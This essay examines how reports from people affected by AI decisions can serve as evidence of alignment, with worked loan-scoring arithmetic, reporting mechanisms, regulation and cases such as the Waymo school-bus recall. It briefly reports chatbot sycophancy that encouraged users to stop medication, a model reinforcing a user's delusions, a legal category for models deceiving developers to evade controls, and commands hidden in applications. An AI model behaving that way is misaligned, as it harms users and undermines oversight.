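# Reports from people affected by AI decisions as evidence of alignment

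## Who is affected by an AI decision, and why evaluations seldom hear from them

AI systems now help to decide who gets a loan, which job applications a recruiter reads, what goes into a patient's medical record and which posts stay online. Most of the people affected did not choose the system and do not operate it. Some complain, appeal, fill in an incident form or answer a survey. Any such account of what a system did to someone is a report, and an evaluator can use reports to measure alignment, meaning whether a system pursues acceptable goals in acceptable ways. A report is evidence about alignment if it should change an informed person's estimate of how aligned the system is.

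In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a self-employed courier applies online for an $8,000 loan to replace a van. A model scores the application, and the lender refuses it, citing "credit history". The courier has never missed a payment, but the credit file the model used includes a default by someone else with a similar name. The courier doesn't know the default is in the file, and the lender has no reason to doubt it, so neither has enough information to spot the mistake.

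Suppose the same lender receives 10,000 applications. Its model refuses 3,000 of them, and 600 of those refusals are wrong, meaning that a careful person with an accurate file would have approved the loan under the lender's own rules. One refusal in five is therefore a mistake, and 6 percent of all applicants are wrongly refused. The figure of 600 is assumed, since no real lender can look it up. Wrong and right refusals look the same in its records.

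### Four roles, and how they move

The firm that built the scoring model is its developer, and the lender that put it into service is the deployer. The user is whoever operates the system and receives its output. Here that is the loan officer who opens the file and sees a score, or the lender itself if no officer looks. The courier is the affected person, meaning someone a system decides about or acts on who is not operating it.

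*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute on monitoring AI after its release, describes a similar chain but divides the supply side more finely. The chain runs from the "hosts" that make models available, through the companies that build applications on them and the people and organisations that use those applications, to "affected people". The essay also counts indirect effects, such as a change in someone's access to material resources. On that reading, the courier's part-time helper, who loses shifts because there is no van, is affected too. A lender has a list of everyone its model scored, but nobody has a list of the people affected indirectly.

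The roles attach to a situation and not to a person, as a few cases make clear.

| Setting | Developer | Deployer | User | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | Software firm | Lender | Loan officer | Applicant |
| AI note-taker in a clinic | Software firm | Hospital | Clinician | Patient |
| Content moderation | Platform's engineers or a vendor | Platform | Platform's moderation staff | Person whose post comes down |
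| Driverless taxi | Vehicle company | Taxi service | Passenger | Pedestrian, cyclist |

In the clinic, an AI note-taker listens to the consultation and drafts a record, which the clinician reads, corrects and signs. The patient is in the room and does about half the talking, but doesn't operate the software and may never see what it wrote. The clinician may save ten minutes by using it, but the patient is the one at risk if the draft omits a drug allergy.

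Moderation is more confusing because the affected person is also a user of the platform, and any satisfaction survey the platform runs will count them as one. The classifier that takes down their post is a separate system. The platform operates it and receives its output, which is roughly a probability that the post breaks a rule. A company could collect a million user ratings without learning anything about its classifier. A person can also be a user of one AI system and affected by another on the same day. Someone who drafts a job application with a chatbot in the morning is a user, and when the employer's screening model ranks the application that afternoon, they are an affected person.

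### Direct and social alignment

Whether the courier's refusal counts against the model's alignment depends on whose goals the model is supposed to serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes the goals of the entity operating it, from social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on larger groups or society, including externalities (costs that fall on people outside the transaction).

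The lender would like to have the 600 good customers its model refused, so the model partly fails the lender as well as the applicants. But finding those customers can cost more than they bring in. Suppose the lender earns $300 on a good loan, and a manual check of one refusal costs $100 and always finds the mistake if there is one. Checking all 3,000 refusals would cost $300,000 and recover 600 good loans worth $180,000, a loss of $120,000. A lender that cares only about its own profit would therefore leave the errors alone, and the model as it stands does what its operator wants.

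Now add the applicants. If a wrong refusal costs each of the 600 people an amount *h*, checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together once

600 × (300 + *h*) > 300,000,

which holds as soon as *h* exceeds $200. A courier who has to rent a van for a week or two while looking for another lender could well lose more than that. For any *h* above $200 the system passes the test of direct alignment and fails the social one, and it does so without a bug in the lender's sense of the word. The sum also presupposes that somebody knows the number 600. A lender that has never checked its refusals does not know it, and has little financial reason to find out.

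Direct and social problems also need different remedies. Korinek and Balwit argue that direct problems call for more robust implementation. Social problems typically come from a conflict between what an individual wants and what the group needs, which better engineering does not settle. For these they look to governance, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new norms that apply to AI systems themselves. The narrow sense of "alignment" leaves out the 600 people whose reports are in question, although some readers will feel, perhaps rightly, that the broader sense stretches the word to cover what used to be consumer protection.

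### What usually feeds an evaluation

Companies rely mainly on benchmarks, user ratings and expert review to decide whether a model is good enough. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the running log of changes to ChatGPT, contain examples of each. In June 2025 the company supported the release of o3-pro with academic benchmarks and expert reviewers' preferences. In March 2026 it explained an update to GPT-5.3 Instant by citing user feedback about tone and conversational flow, problems that it said benchmarks do not always reveal. All of this evidence concerns what the user gets. That is a sensible place to start for a chatbot, since the user often bears the consequences of a bad answer. When a system makes decisions about somebody else, the lack of evidence about that person is a serious gap, and it has a different cause for each kind of input.

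A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. For a lender, the obvious choice is its archive of past loans, where the answer is whether the borrower repaid. The archive excludes applicants who were refused, so the model could turn away the same 600 applicants who would have repaid every time and its score would not change.

User ratings come from the loan officers, who see a fast score in a tidy interface and may like it very much. Ratings are an imperfect record even of what users need, but the more obvious problem here is that the courier never gets the rating form.

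Even expert review would miss the mistake in the courier's case. A credit specialist can disagree with the model, but would also see a default in the courier's file and agree with the refusal. The file doesn't match what happened, and the specialist has only the file. The best argument for listening to affected people is that they sometimes know a fact that isn't in the available records, however carefully someone reads them.

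Tests before release are also limited because, as Stein and Dunlop point out, exam questions cannot establish a model's potential for harm at the level of society, and nobody can anticipate many of its eventual uses. Developers do look beyond such tests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes test scenarios that check whether models follow the company's published rules for their behaviour, and says that public criticism and feedback forms have led to many changes in those rules. Anyone can send such feedback, whether or not they use the models, but they have to know that an OpenAI model was involved, and affected people often do not know that AI was involved at all.

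Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that this is more than an oversight. They say that discussion of AI risk treats risk as an objective property of models, even though people choose what to name and measure, and that this technical framing favours technical fixes over questions of rights and remedy. The lender example partly supports their argument. Someone chose to define "performance" as repayment among approved borrowers, which excluded refused applicants from the evaluation before testing began. This does not show that measurement is the wrong approach, because a lender would find its mistakes if it measured a random sample of its refusals against accurate files.

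Official guidance already asks for something similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with a playbook of suggested actions. Item MEASURE 3.3 in *Measure*, the playbook's section on evaluation, calls for processes that let end users and "impacted communities" "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and for organisations to integrate that feedback into "AI system evaluation metrics". The stated reason is that many outcomes may not be visible to the people who build and deploy a system.

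The last requirement of MEASURE 3.3 is the most demanding. Many organisations have a complaints desk, but they would also have to include complaints in the metrics they use to judge the system. A lending model with excellent repayment figures would then be rated lower if many people had made well-founded appeals against its decisions.

NIST's six suggested actions are weaker than the heading. One is to analyse the "type and rate of end user appeal requests", and another is to measure how well error reporting works for end users and operators. Only one of the six explicitly mentions the community. If "end user" has its ordinary meaning, a lender could carry out much of the list by talking to its loan officers. Still, one action is to measure how many people take part in feedback and how many know that they can, which is the information needed to interpret a small number of complaints. Elsewhere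 on the page, NIST asks organisations to consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the deployer decide how much consultation is necessary. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, had objected to this tendency in a comment on the framework's second draft, writing that communities affected by AI must have more than a "consultative" role. NIST is now revising the framework.

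### What developers have promised to third parties

Two leading developers have put into writing how their models should treat people who are not giving the instructions. One is Anthropic, which uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, such as users and the businesses that build products on Claude. It distinguishes them from people "whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as "third parties in the conversation". Helpfulness typically means helpfulness to principals. If the lender had Claude read its applications, Claude should give weight to the courier's interests but not take instructions from the courier.

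OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a "developer" as a customer who builds on the company's models, which can mislead because in the lender's case that customer would be the deployer. That version aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others". In October 2026 the company reorganised the text around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way for models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One value is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does.

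Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the same revision moved one of the protections, the principle of controlling side effects, from the "root" level, which nobody in a conversation can override, to the user level, where the user explicitly can. Side effects often fall on people other than the user. The practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz cites an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that users could already override the principle, but still regrets the change.

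These promises of consideration give the affected person no channel of their own. Under the 2025 rules, text that a user pastes in or a model finds in a document carries no authority. This is sensible, because otherwise an applicant could hide a command to approve the loan in the application form. The model can therefore treat the courier's words as information, but not as instructions. Even a model that weighs the courier's interests conscientiously will rely on the file, which is wrong. Neither document binds a lender that has bought a conventional scoring model from another firm.

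### Four claims a report might support

So suppose the courier writes in. The letter might support any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

A single report can establish that the lender refused this applicant and that the refusal was wrong, if someone checks it. The email proves the refusal, and bank statements and a corrected credit file prove that it was wrong.

**A pattern exists.** If forty people write in, and most of them have common surnames and someone else's default on their file, there is reason to suspect a shared fault, provided that they did not all copy the same template from a web forum. Forty letters with nothing in common would each support the first claim, but together they would be little evidence of a pattern.

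**The harm is common, or rare.** This claim requires a denominator, the number of people the system decided about, and some idea of who stayed silent. Forty justified complaints are equally compatible with forty wrong refusals and with 600. A newspaper goes beyond this evidence if it concludes that the model is turning away large numbers of honest borrowers. So does a lender that divides forty by 3,000 and reports an error rate of 1.3 percent, when the true share of wrong refusals is 20 percent.

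The courier would get the same email whether the credit bureau merged two people's records, the model gave old defaults too much weight, or the lender set its cut-off too high, so the email doesn't show what caused the decision. The direct test is to correct the courier's file, run the model again with everything else unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. This needs only one case, so an investigator can sometimes find a cause long before anyone knows how common the harm is. But it also requires access to the model, which the lender and the developer have and the courier does not.

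## Reports that affected people send in

The courier's letter will probably go to the lender's complaints desk, where an employee may correct one credit file and close the case. If thirty-nine other people write in over the same few months, different employees may close those cases too, without anyone noticing that most of the letters describe the same fault.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose aggregated individual reporting, a standing mechanism that collects reports about one AI system, combines them over time and acts on the result. Before it can start, someone has to decide which system to evaluate, who counts as affected, and which organisation will be the administrator that gathers and interprets the reports.

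Even defining the system takes some care. If the lender defines it as the scoring model alone, the courier has nothing to report, since the model gave a reasonable score to the file it received. The courier's report falls within scope if the system includes everything between the application form and the refusal email, including the credit data. Dai and colleagues warn that a company running its own mechanism may inadvertently restrict the scope of the system, as the lender could by choosing the narrower definition. The affected population is easier to define. It is all 10,000 applicants, including those who got a loan but on worse terms than they should have.

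Once the mechanism is running, applicants report specific experiences. The administrator combines these reports as they arrive into a detailed picture of how the system behaves, and acts when the picture meets some condition. Suppose 40 refused applicants fill in the lender's form, and 25 say that the default on their file belongs to someone else. The lender had already decided that ten reports of the same fault in a quarter would trigger an investigation, so it asks the credit bureau how the bureau matches names to records, gets the 25 files corrected and reruns the model on them.

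A well-run complaints desk would also have repaired those 25 files. But the investigation can also help people who never wrote, because once the lender knows what the fault looks like, it can search all 3,000 refusals for mismatched names. Combining reports also helps the people who send them. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm when they didn't know how it had treated others. The courier, too, has only one refusal and nothing to compare it with.

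The affected population in this proposal can include users and their "loved ones", clinicians and patients, or loan applicants, but the worked examples mostly rely on reports from users. A hospital collects reports from the healthcare workers who use an AI note-taker, and OpenAI would collect them from ChatGPT's users. Only the loan example, which is hypothetical, relies on people who don't operate the system. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

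### Who should run it

The developer, the deployer or an outside body could administer the mechanism, and each has a different weakness.

| Administrator | Information | Power | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows when it changed the system and can gather more data | Can change the system itself | May ignore bad results or keep them private |
| Deployer | Has its own case files and can question its staff | Can change how staff use the system and press the developer for a fix | Bears some of the cost of errors, but also saves money by automating |
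| Outsider, such as a regulator or charity | Has little beyond the reports | Can use publicity or the courts, but cannot change the system | Wants to find problems, but may run out of money |

The hospital in the note-taker example is a deployer. It doesn't own the software, but it can tell clinicians to double-check certain kinds of entry, and it can send its findings to the company that makes the product. It also has the software's drafts and the clinicians' edits, so it can check a report against them.

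Outsiders who collect reports have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension called RegretsReporter and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, was more successful. Dai and colleagues credit it with helping drivers organise and with directly affecting legislation. UberCheats, a browser extension for gig workers, was praised but then disappeared. An outside body with a two-year grant will struggle to monitor a system that is used for ten years.

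For the lender, the incentive is a matter of arithmetic. Checking a refusal costs $100 and earns $300 if the refusal turns out to be wrong, so checking pays when the chance of a mistake, *p*, satisfies

300*p* > 100,

or in other words when more than one checked refusal in three is wrong. Across all refusals the share is only one in five. But if 25 of the forty people who complain are right, checking their cases costs $4,000 and brings in $7,500. Complaints could therefore give a purely self-interested lender a reason to look, provided that they are right often enough and that the form is cheap to run. The lender would still have no reason to publish what it found.

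### What the form has to capture

The administrator first has to decide who may report, and then how to reach them. A button in the software would reach loan officers. A link in the refusal email would reach every refused applicant when they have something to say. A pedestrian nearly hit by a driverless taxi gets no email, so the best place for the reporting address is probably the side of the car.

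The questions on the form depend on the harm the administrator hopes to find. In Dai and colleagues' loan example, a non-profit collects each applicant's demographic details and claim of possible discrimination, then looks for groups that suffer harm at disproportionate rates, such as financially healthy Black applicants. That form suits this purpose but would miss the mixed-up credit files, unless the fault was concentrated in one group. A free-text box would catch it, but a person or software would have to read and sort the answers. The administrator could also ask how serious the problem was and what the person thinks should have happened instead.

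Some problems build up over weeks, so a form with one box for "date of incident" will not fit every problem.

It also matters whether an investigator can reproduce the event. In the lender's case, an application number is enough to rerun the model on a corrected file if the lender has kept the original data and the version of the model that was running that day. A chatbot may give a different answer each time, so the original transcript is better evidence than another attempt. Nobody can exactly restage an event involving a vehicle on a public road, so the investigator will want the time, the place and preferably a video.

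The US consumer finance complaint system passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. An aggregated mechanism could also announce what it found and contact the people who had reported the problem. Publishing interim summaries might encourage others to come forward by showing them that they aren't alone, but it might also encourage copying. People who have read that the lender mixes up names may start to see mixed-up names, and the lender will then have to check a sample of their files before it can treat forty reports as forty independent observations. Organised groups could also flood the form, much as they post bad reviews of films they haven't seen.

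### Incident databases and flaw disclosure

People can already submit AI failures to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that a non-governmental project maintains. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues point out that these collections mostly hold news events and cover any AI system. For example, one entry in the Incident Database describes police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The case is serious, but the entry is about how the police used the software and contains little about how often it picks out the wrong person. Counting such entries gives a rough idea of which kinds of harm make the news. The courier's refusal would never make the news, and if the courier submitted it anyway, it would be listed among unrelated incidents, with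 nothing to connect it to the other 599 wrong refusals.

Flaw disclosure comes from computer security. Someone who finds a fault tells the company responsible, which fixes it and sometimes pays a reward called a bug bounty. Longpre and colleagues (2025) surveyed such methods for AI and drew up a sample reporting process. Dai and colleagues would reuse much of that process, but they object that flaw disclosure usually handles reports one by one, without combining them to evaluate the system. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, is limited because companies often do it before release and with testers they have chosen.

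One report is sometimes enough. If a programmer at the credit bureau finds the line of code that merges people with similar names, the bureau doesn't need to wait for 24 more reports. Flaw disclosure works well when the finder can probe the system and demonstrate the fault. Someone who has seen only one refusal email usually can't do that, so reports from many people help.

Governments already collect reports of harm in medicine, aviation and other fields. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar system for AI. Such a system has to specify which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may send one and by when, who sees it, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues would require the main AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and let others report lesser harms voluntarily.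 They would start narrow because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports and make reports of dangerous events harder to find.

That is a sensible way to look for disasters, but it works badly for cases like the courier's. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $500, then 600 of them cost $300,000, yet none would count as severe on its own. Catching such cases depends on how well the voluntary part works, and Gailmard and colleagues intend that part mainly for "downstream users, integrators, and end-users." They also note that people tend to under-report in voluntary schemes even when the law protects those who report. The AI Incident Database has no such formal protections.

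### Legal channels for people who are not users

Under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or customer, or to have suffered harm. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because Article 85 is not among the listed exceptions.

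The duties that a courier in Europe would most want to invoke are the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include credit scoring. These rules apply only from 2 December 2027, under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026. Even then, they will not cover a model already in service unless its design changes significantly after that date. For now, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement covers prohibited practices, transparency, staff knowledge of AI and the rules for general-purpose models. A more basic difficulty is that an Article 85 complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and a lender can wrongly refuse someone credit without breaching it.

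The Commission's AI Office handles complaints about systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and about AI inside very large platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube and TikTok among the platforms, and notes that complaints about other systems go to national authorities. The courier's complaint would go to a national authority.

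People whose complaints fall under the AI Office can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, an online form available in any official EU language. They must name the country, describe the alleged breach in detail, identify themselves and give contact details. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. People affected by an AI company's system cannot use the separate whistleblower channel, which accepts anonymous reports but is open only to employees and others with professional ties to the company.

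Authorities must take complaints into account in their monitoring, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a new decision. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works, which the courier cannot do. A complaint could therefore be valuable even if the person who sent it knows very little, as long as an official follows it up.

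California's public channel is for much rarer events. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a confidential portal for this. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of incident:

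- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

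A report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and a bystander who might witness an injury would have trouble doing that. Only people inside the company are likely to see the deception. The office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. From January 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so unreviewed reports will not even be counted.

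Another clause of the law may be more useful to ordinary people. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the developer. The law doesn't limit this to customers or account holders, but it also doesn't require the developer to reply, count the messages or look for patterns in them. As with OpenAI's feedback forms, the sender has to know whose model was involved. The courier knows only the lender's name, and the firm that built the scoring model is probably too small for the Californian law to cover.

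### School buses and robotaxis

One set of reports about an AI system led to a recall. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a media report of the incident, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

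The news prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. It found that Waymo's cars had been passing its buses illegally since the first week of classes in August. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing.

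In November Austin ISD sent Waymo a list of 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. The district said that five of them came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

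The district's figures allow a rough check on whether the update worked. At 1.5 a week, 19 violations span about thirteen weeks. Fourteen came before Waymo's letter, and five in the less than three weeks between that letter and NHTSA's email, so the violations were not becoming less frequent. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) gives 17 November as the date by which every affected car had the update. Some of the five may therefore have involved cars still running the old version, which weakens the evidence against the new software.

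On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of the software update they had already received. The violations continued, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the old software cannot explain. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the district's total at 24 violations by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) reported 23, along with nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

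On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents took place after November 2025. Waymo responded that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it, so some violations may have gone uncited.

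The Austin reports are unusually good evidence. They concern one identifiable system and one kind of failure, and anyone can check them against the video. They showed that the fault existed and, more importantly, that it continued after an attempted repair. The district couldn't calculate how often Waymo cars pass stopped buses illegally, because it didn't know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. Waymo could probably work out that number from its driving logs.

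The reports exist because the school district had already put cameras on its buses to catch human motorists, and because it had police to review the footage and a lawyer to write the letter, none of which the courier has. The children at risk didn't write in, and neither did the drivers a few feet away, so the system of volunteered reports doesn't deserve the credit. The district had accidentally assembled most of an aggregated reporting mechanism, and NHTSA supplied the power to act on it.

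### Relatives of chatbot users

Someone other than the user may be the one who notices that a chatbot is doing harm. In 2025 people described on Reddit how a partner or family member had sunk into "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, and national magazines and newspapers covered the story. Dai and colleagues use such a case to illustrate what a reporting form might need to accept. In their example, the model has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one".

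Users are poor witnesses to this kind of harm. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed their destiny is unlikely to complain about it and may well give it a high rating. A relative can notice how the person has changed over the past month, and may be affected too, through a broken relationship or the work of caring for someone in crisis. But the relative often hasn't seen the conversation. They can report that the person changed during a period of heavy chatbot use, but this doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the crisis, made an existing one worse, or was just where the crisis became visible.

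Another ChatGPT problem that spring drew a very different response. In late April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served as a crude count of reports, since they made it obvious that very many people had seen the same thing. Long, separate stories on Reddit did not produce such a count, and no comparably quick and public reversal followed. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two cases. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the previous version but had no previous version that would fix the delusions.

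A form for relatives would at least collect their stories in one place, with dates, so that the developer could see whether they cluster after a particular release. These stories are harder to check than a loan refusal. The developer holds the transcripts, but reading an adult's private conversations because a family member has complained is a serious intrusion, and some complaints will come from estranged spouses or controlling parents. The developer could begin with users who later agree to share their conversations, though most of them will be people who have recovered.

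## Reports that evaluators ask for

The reports discussed so far came from people or organizations that spoke up on their own: a refused applicant filled in a form, a school district wrote to a taxi company, and a worried partner posted on Reddit. An evaluator can instead choose whom to ask for a report. Because it knows how many people it asked and how it picked them, it can calculate what share of them report a problem. It also hears from people who would never have complained, such as an applicant who assumes the refusal was correct.

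Collecting large numbers of existing posts doesn't have the same effect. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Without ChatGPT usage data, nobody could tell from the posts how common such use was.

### Surveying a random sample

Suppose the lender picks 300 of its 3,000 refused applicants at random. It calls each one, goes through the entries in their credit file and asks whether any are wrong. It then checks the disputed entries, corrects the file where the applicant is right, and has a careful employee decide the application again under the lender's own rules. The lender needs to call because nobody can tell from the file alone that a default in it belongs to someone else. Applicants can also be sincerely mistaken about whether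 they qualified, so the lender has to recheck their cases.

If 60 of the 300 refusals turn out to be wrong, the lender's estimate is that 20 percent of all its refusals are. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. Here 0.20 and 0.80 are the shares of wrong and right refusals, and 1.96 is the multiplier that goes with 95 percent confidence. The lender can therefore put the error rate between 15.5 and 24.5 percent, which means between 465 and 735 wrongly refused people. The true number, which it doesn't know, is 600. Because the sample covers a tenth of all refusals, a standard correction narrows the margin slightly, to 4.3 points.

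Suppose the lender advertises its complaints form instead, and 500 refused applicants write in. It checks all 500 cases and finds that 300 were wrongly refused. The checks cost $50,000, compared with $30,000 for the sample, and the lender corrects five times as many wrong refusals. But it still doesn't know how many of the other 2,500 refusals were wrong. If none were, the error rate is 10 percent. If all were, it is 93 percent. The complaints alone can't rule out either extreme, though common sense can.

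The sample recovers 60 good loans worth $18,000, so the lender has a net loss of $12,000, plus the cost of the calls. That is a tenth of what it would lose by checking every refusal.

The estimate can be wrong when people don't answer. Suppose 180 of the 300 pick up the phone, and 45 of them were wrongly refused. That is 25 percent of those who answered, but the lender shouldn't report it as the error rate for the whole sample, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk. Depending on how many of the other 120 were wrongly refused, the rate for all 300 could be anything from 15 to 55 percent. To narrow that range, the lender can pick some of the 120 at random and pursue them with letters, visits or money. If it reaches all 40 of the people it pursues and finds 5 wrong refusals among them, it can assume that about 15 of the 120 were wrongly refused, which brings the total to 60 and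 the estimate back to 20 percent. The margin of error grows to nearly six points, because 40 people now stand in for 120.

A random sample is also a poor way to discover rare faults. If a bug caused only ten of the 3,000 refusals, a sample of 300 would contain one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. One odd case among 60 wrong refusals is easy to dismiss. A complaints form open to everyone is more likely to collect several of the ten, so a lender that can afford both should use both.

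Surveys can also ask what affected people would accept, which evaluators can't determine by checking the files. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more of them. Claimants were less willing than other people to accept such a system.

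An earlier version of the work, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), gives details for 2,449 of these people. Participants rated each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the American sample, people would accept, on average, a 2.4-point loss of accuracy for each week saved. Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than everyone else's, but claimants made up only about a fifth of the sample, so the overall average was about one point from the non-claimants' average and nearly five points from the claimants'. A government that polled the general public would mostly measure the views of people who don't claim benefits.

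Non-claimants also could not accurately predict what claimants wanted. Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as the other group would, and paid those in Britain a small bonus for each accurate guess. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers without systematic error. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, and knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no detectable difference. The gap is small, and the participants came from a paid online survey panel, which probably missed the people least comfortable with computers. But the gap had the same direction in both countries, and it means that a well-meaning official's guess about what claimants want is a poor substitute for asking them.

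### Interviews and panels

A questionnaire can only collect answers to questions somebody thought to ask. In an interview, the courier might also mention that the lender's refusal led another firm to raise its price, or that the helpline was open only during delivery hours.

Interview studies are usually small. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), which concerns benefits systems that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), draws on hour-long Zoom interviews with ten people who had applied for or received food stamps in the United States and had been rejected at least once. Each participant got a $20 gift card, $200 in total. The researchers' time will have cost far more, since someone has to conduct, transcribe and interpret every interview.

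The researchers recruited their participants from a Reddit forum about food stamps. Nine of the ten had a university degree, and on average they rated their digital literacy at 4 out of 5. Such people can explain clearly how a benefits system treated them, but they may have coped with it better than most. Recruiting on Reddit is also likely to miss people who gave up at the online form.

Even a random group of ten refused applicants would be too small to measure an error rate, since the margin of error around a figure of 20 percent would be 25 percentage points. It could still be enough to show that a problem exists. If one refusal in five is wrong, a random group of ten will include at least one wrongly refused person about 89 percent of the time.

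A panel is a group that meets repeatedly, often for years. Its members learn how the system works, and they can object to a plan before it harms anyone. But as they learn, they become less typical of the people they speak for, and whoever convenes the panel can ignore its advice. Both problems came up in Amsterdam, where a panel of welfare recipients and their advocates reviewed a fraud-detection algorithm.

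### Pooling drivers' pay records

People can also give evaluators records instead of recollections. The pricing algorithm behind a rideshare app sets what drivers earn, and few drivers can see what their passengers paid. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe working with a union in Colorado to find out the "take rate", the share of each fare that the platform keeps.

The researchers first planned to put a QR code in each car, which passengers would scan to enter the price they had paid. Union members pointed out that a passenger who complained about this could get a driver removed from the platform. The researchers switched to Argyle, a payroll-data company, which could retrieve a driver's entire Uber history, including passengers' fares, once the driver had linked an account. They had to leave out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include passengers' fares.

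The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. The average passenger paid $24.71, of which Uber kept $7.44, or 30 percent. Uber's share peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24 percent in 2024.

Before FairFare showed drivers their own figures, they guessed on average that Uber was taking 55 percent. The real figure for these drivers was 33 percent, still well above the 21 percent they considered fair. If the union had relied on a survey of drivers' beliefs, it would have entered negotiations with a number 22 points too high, and Uber would have known the correct one.

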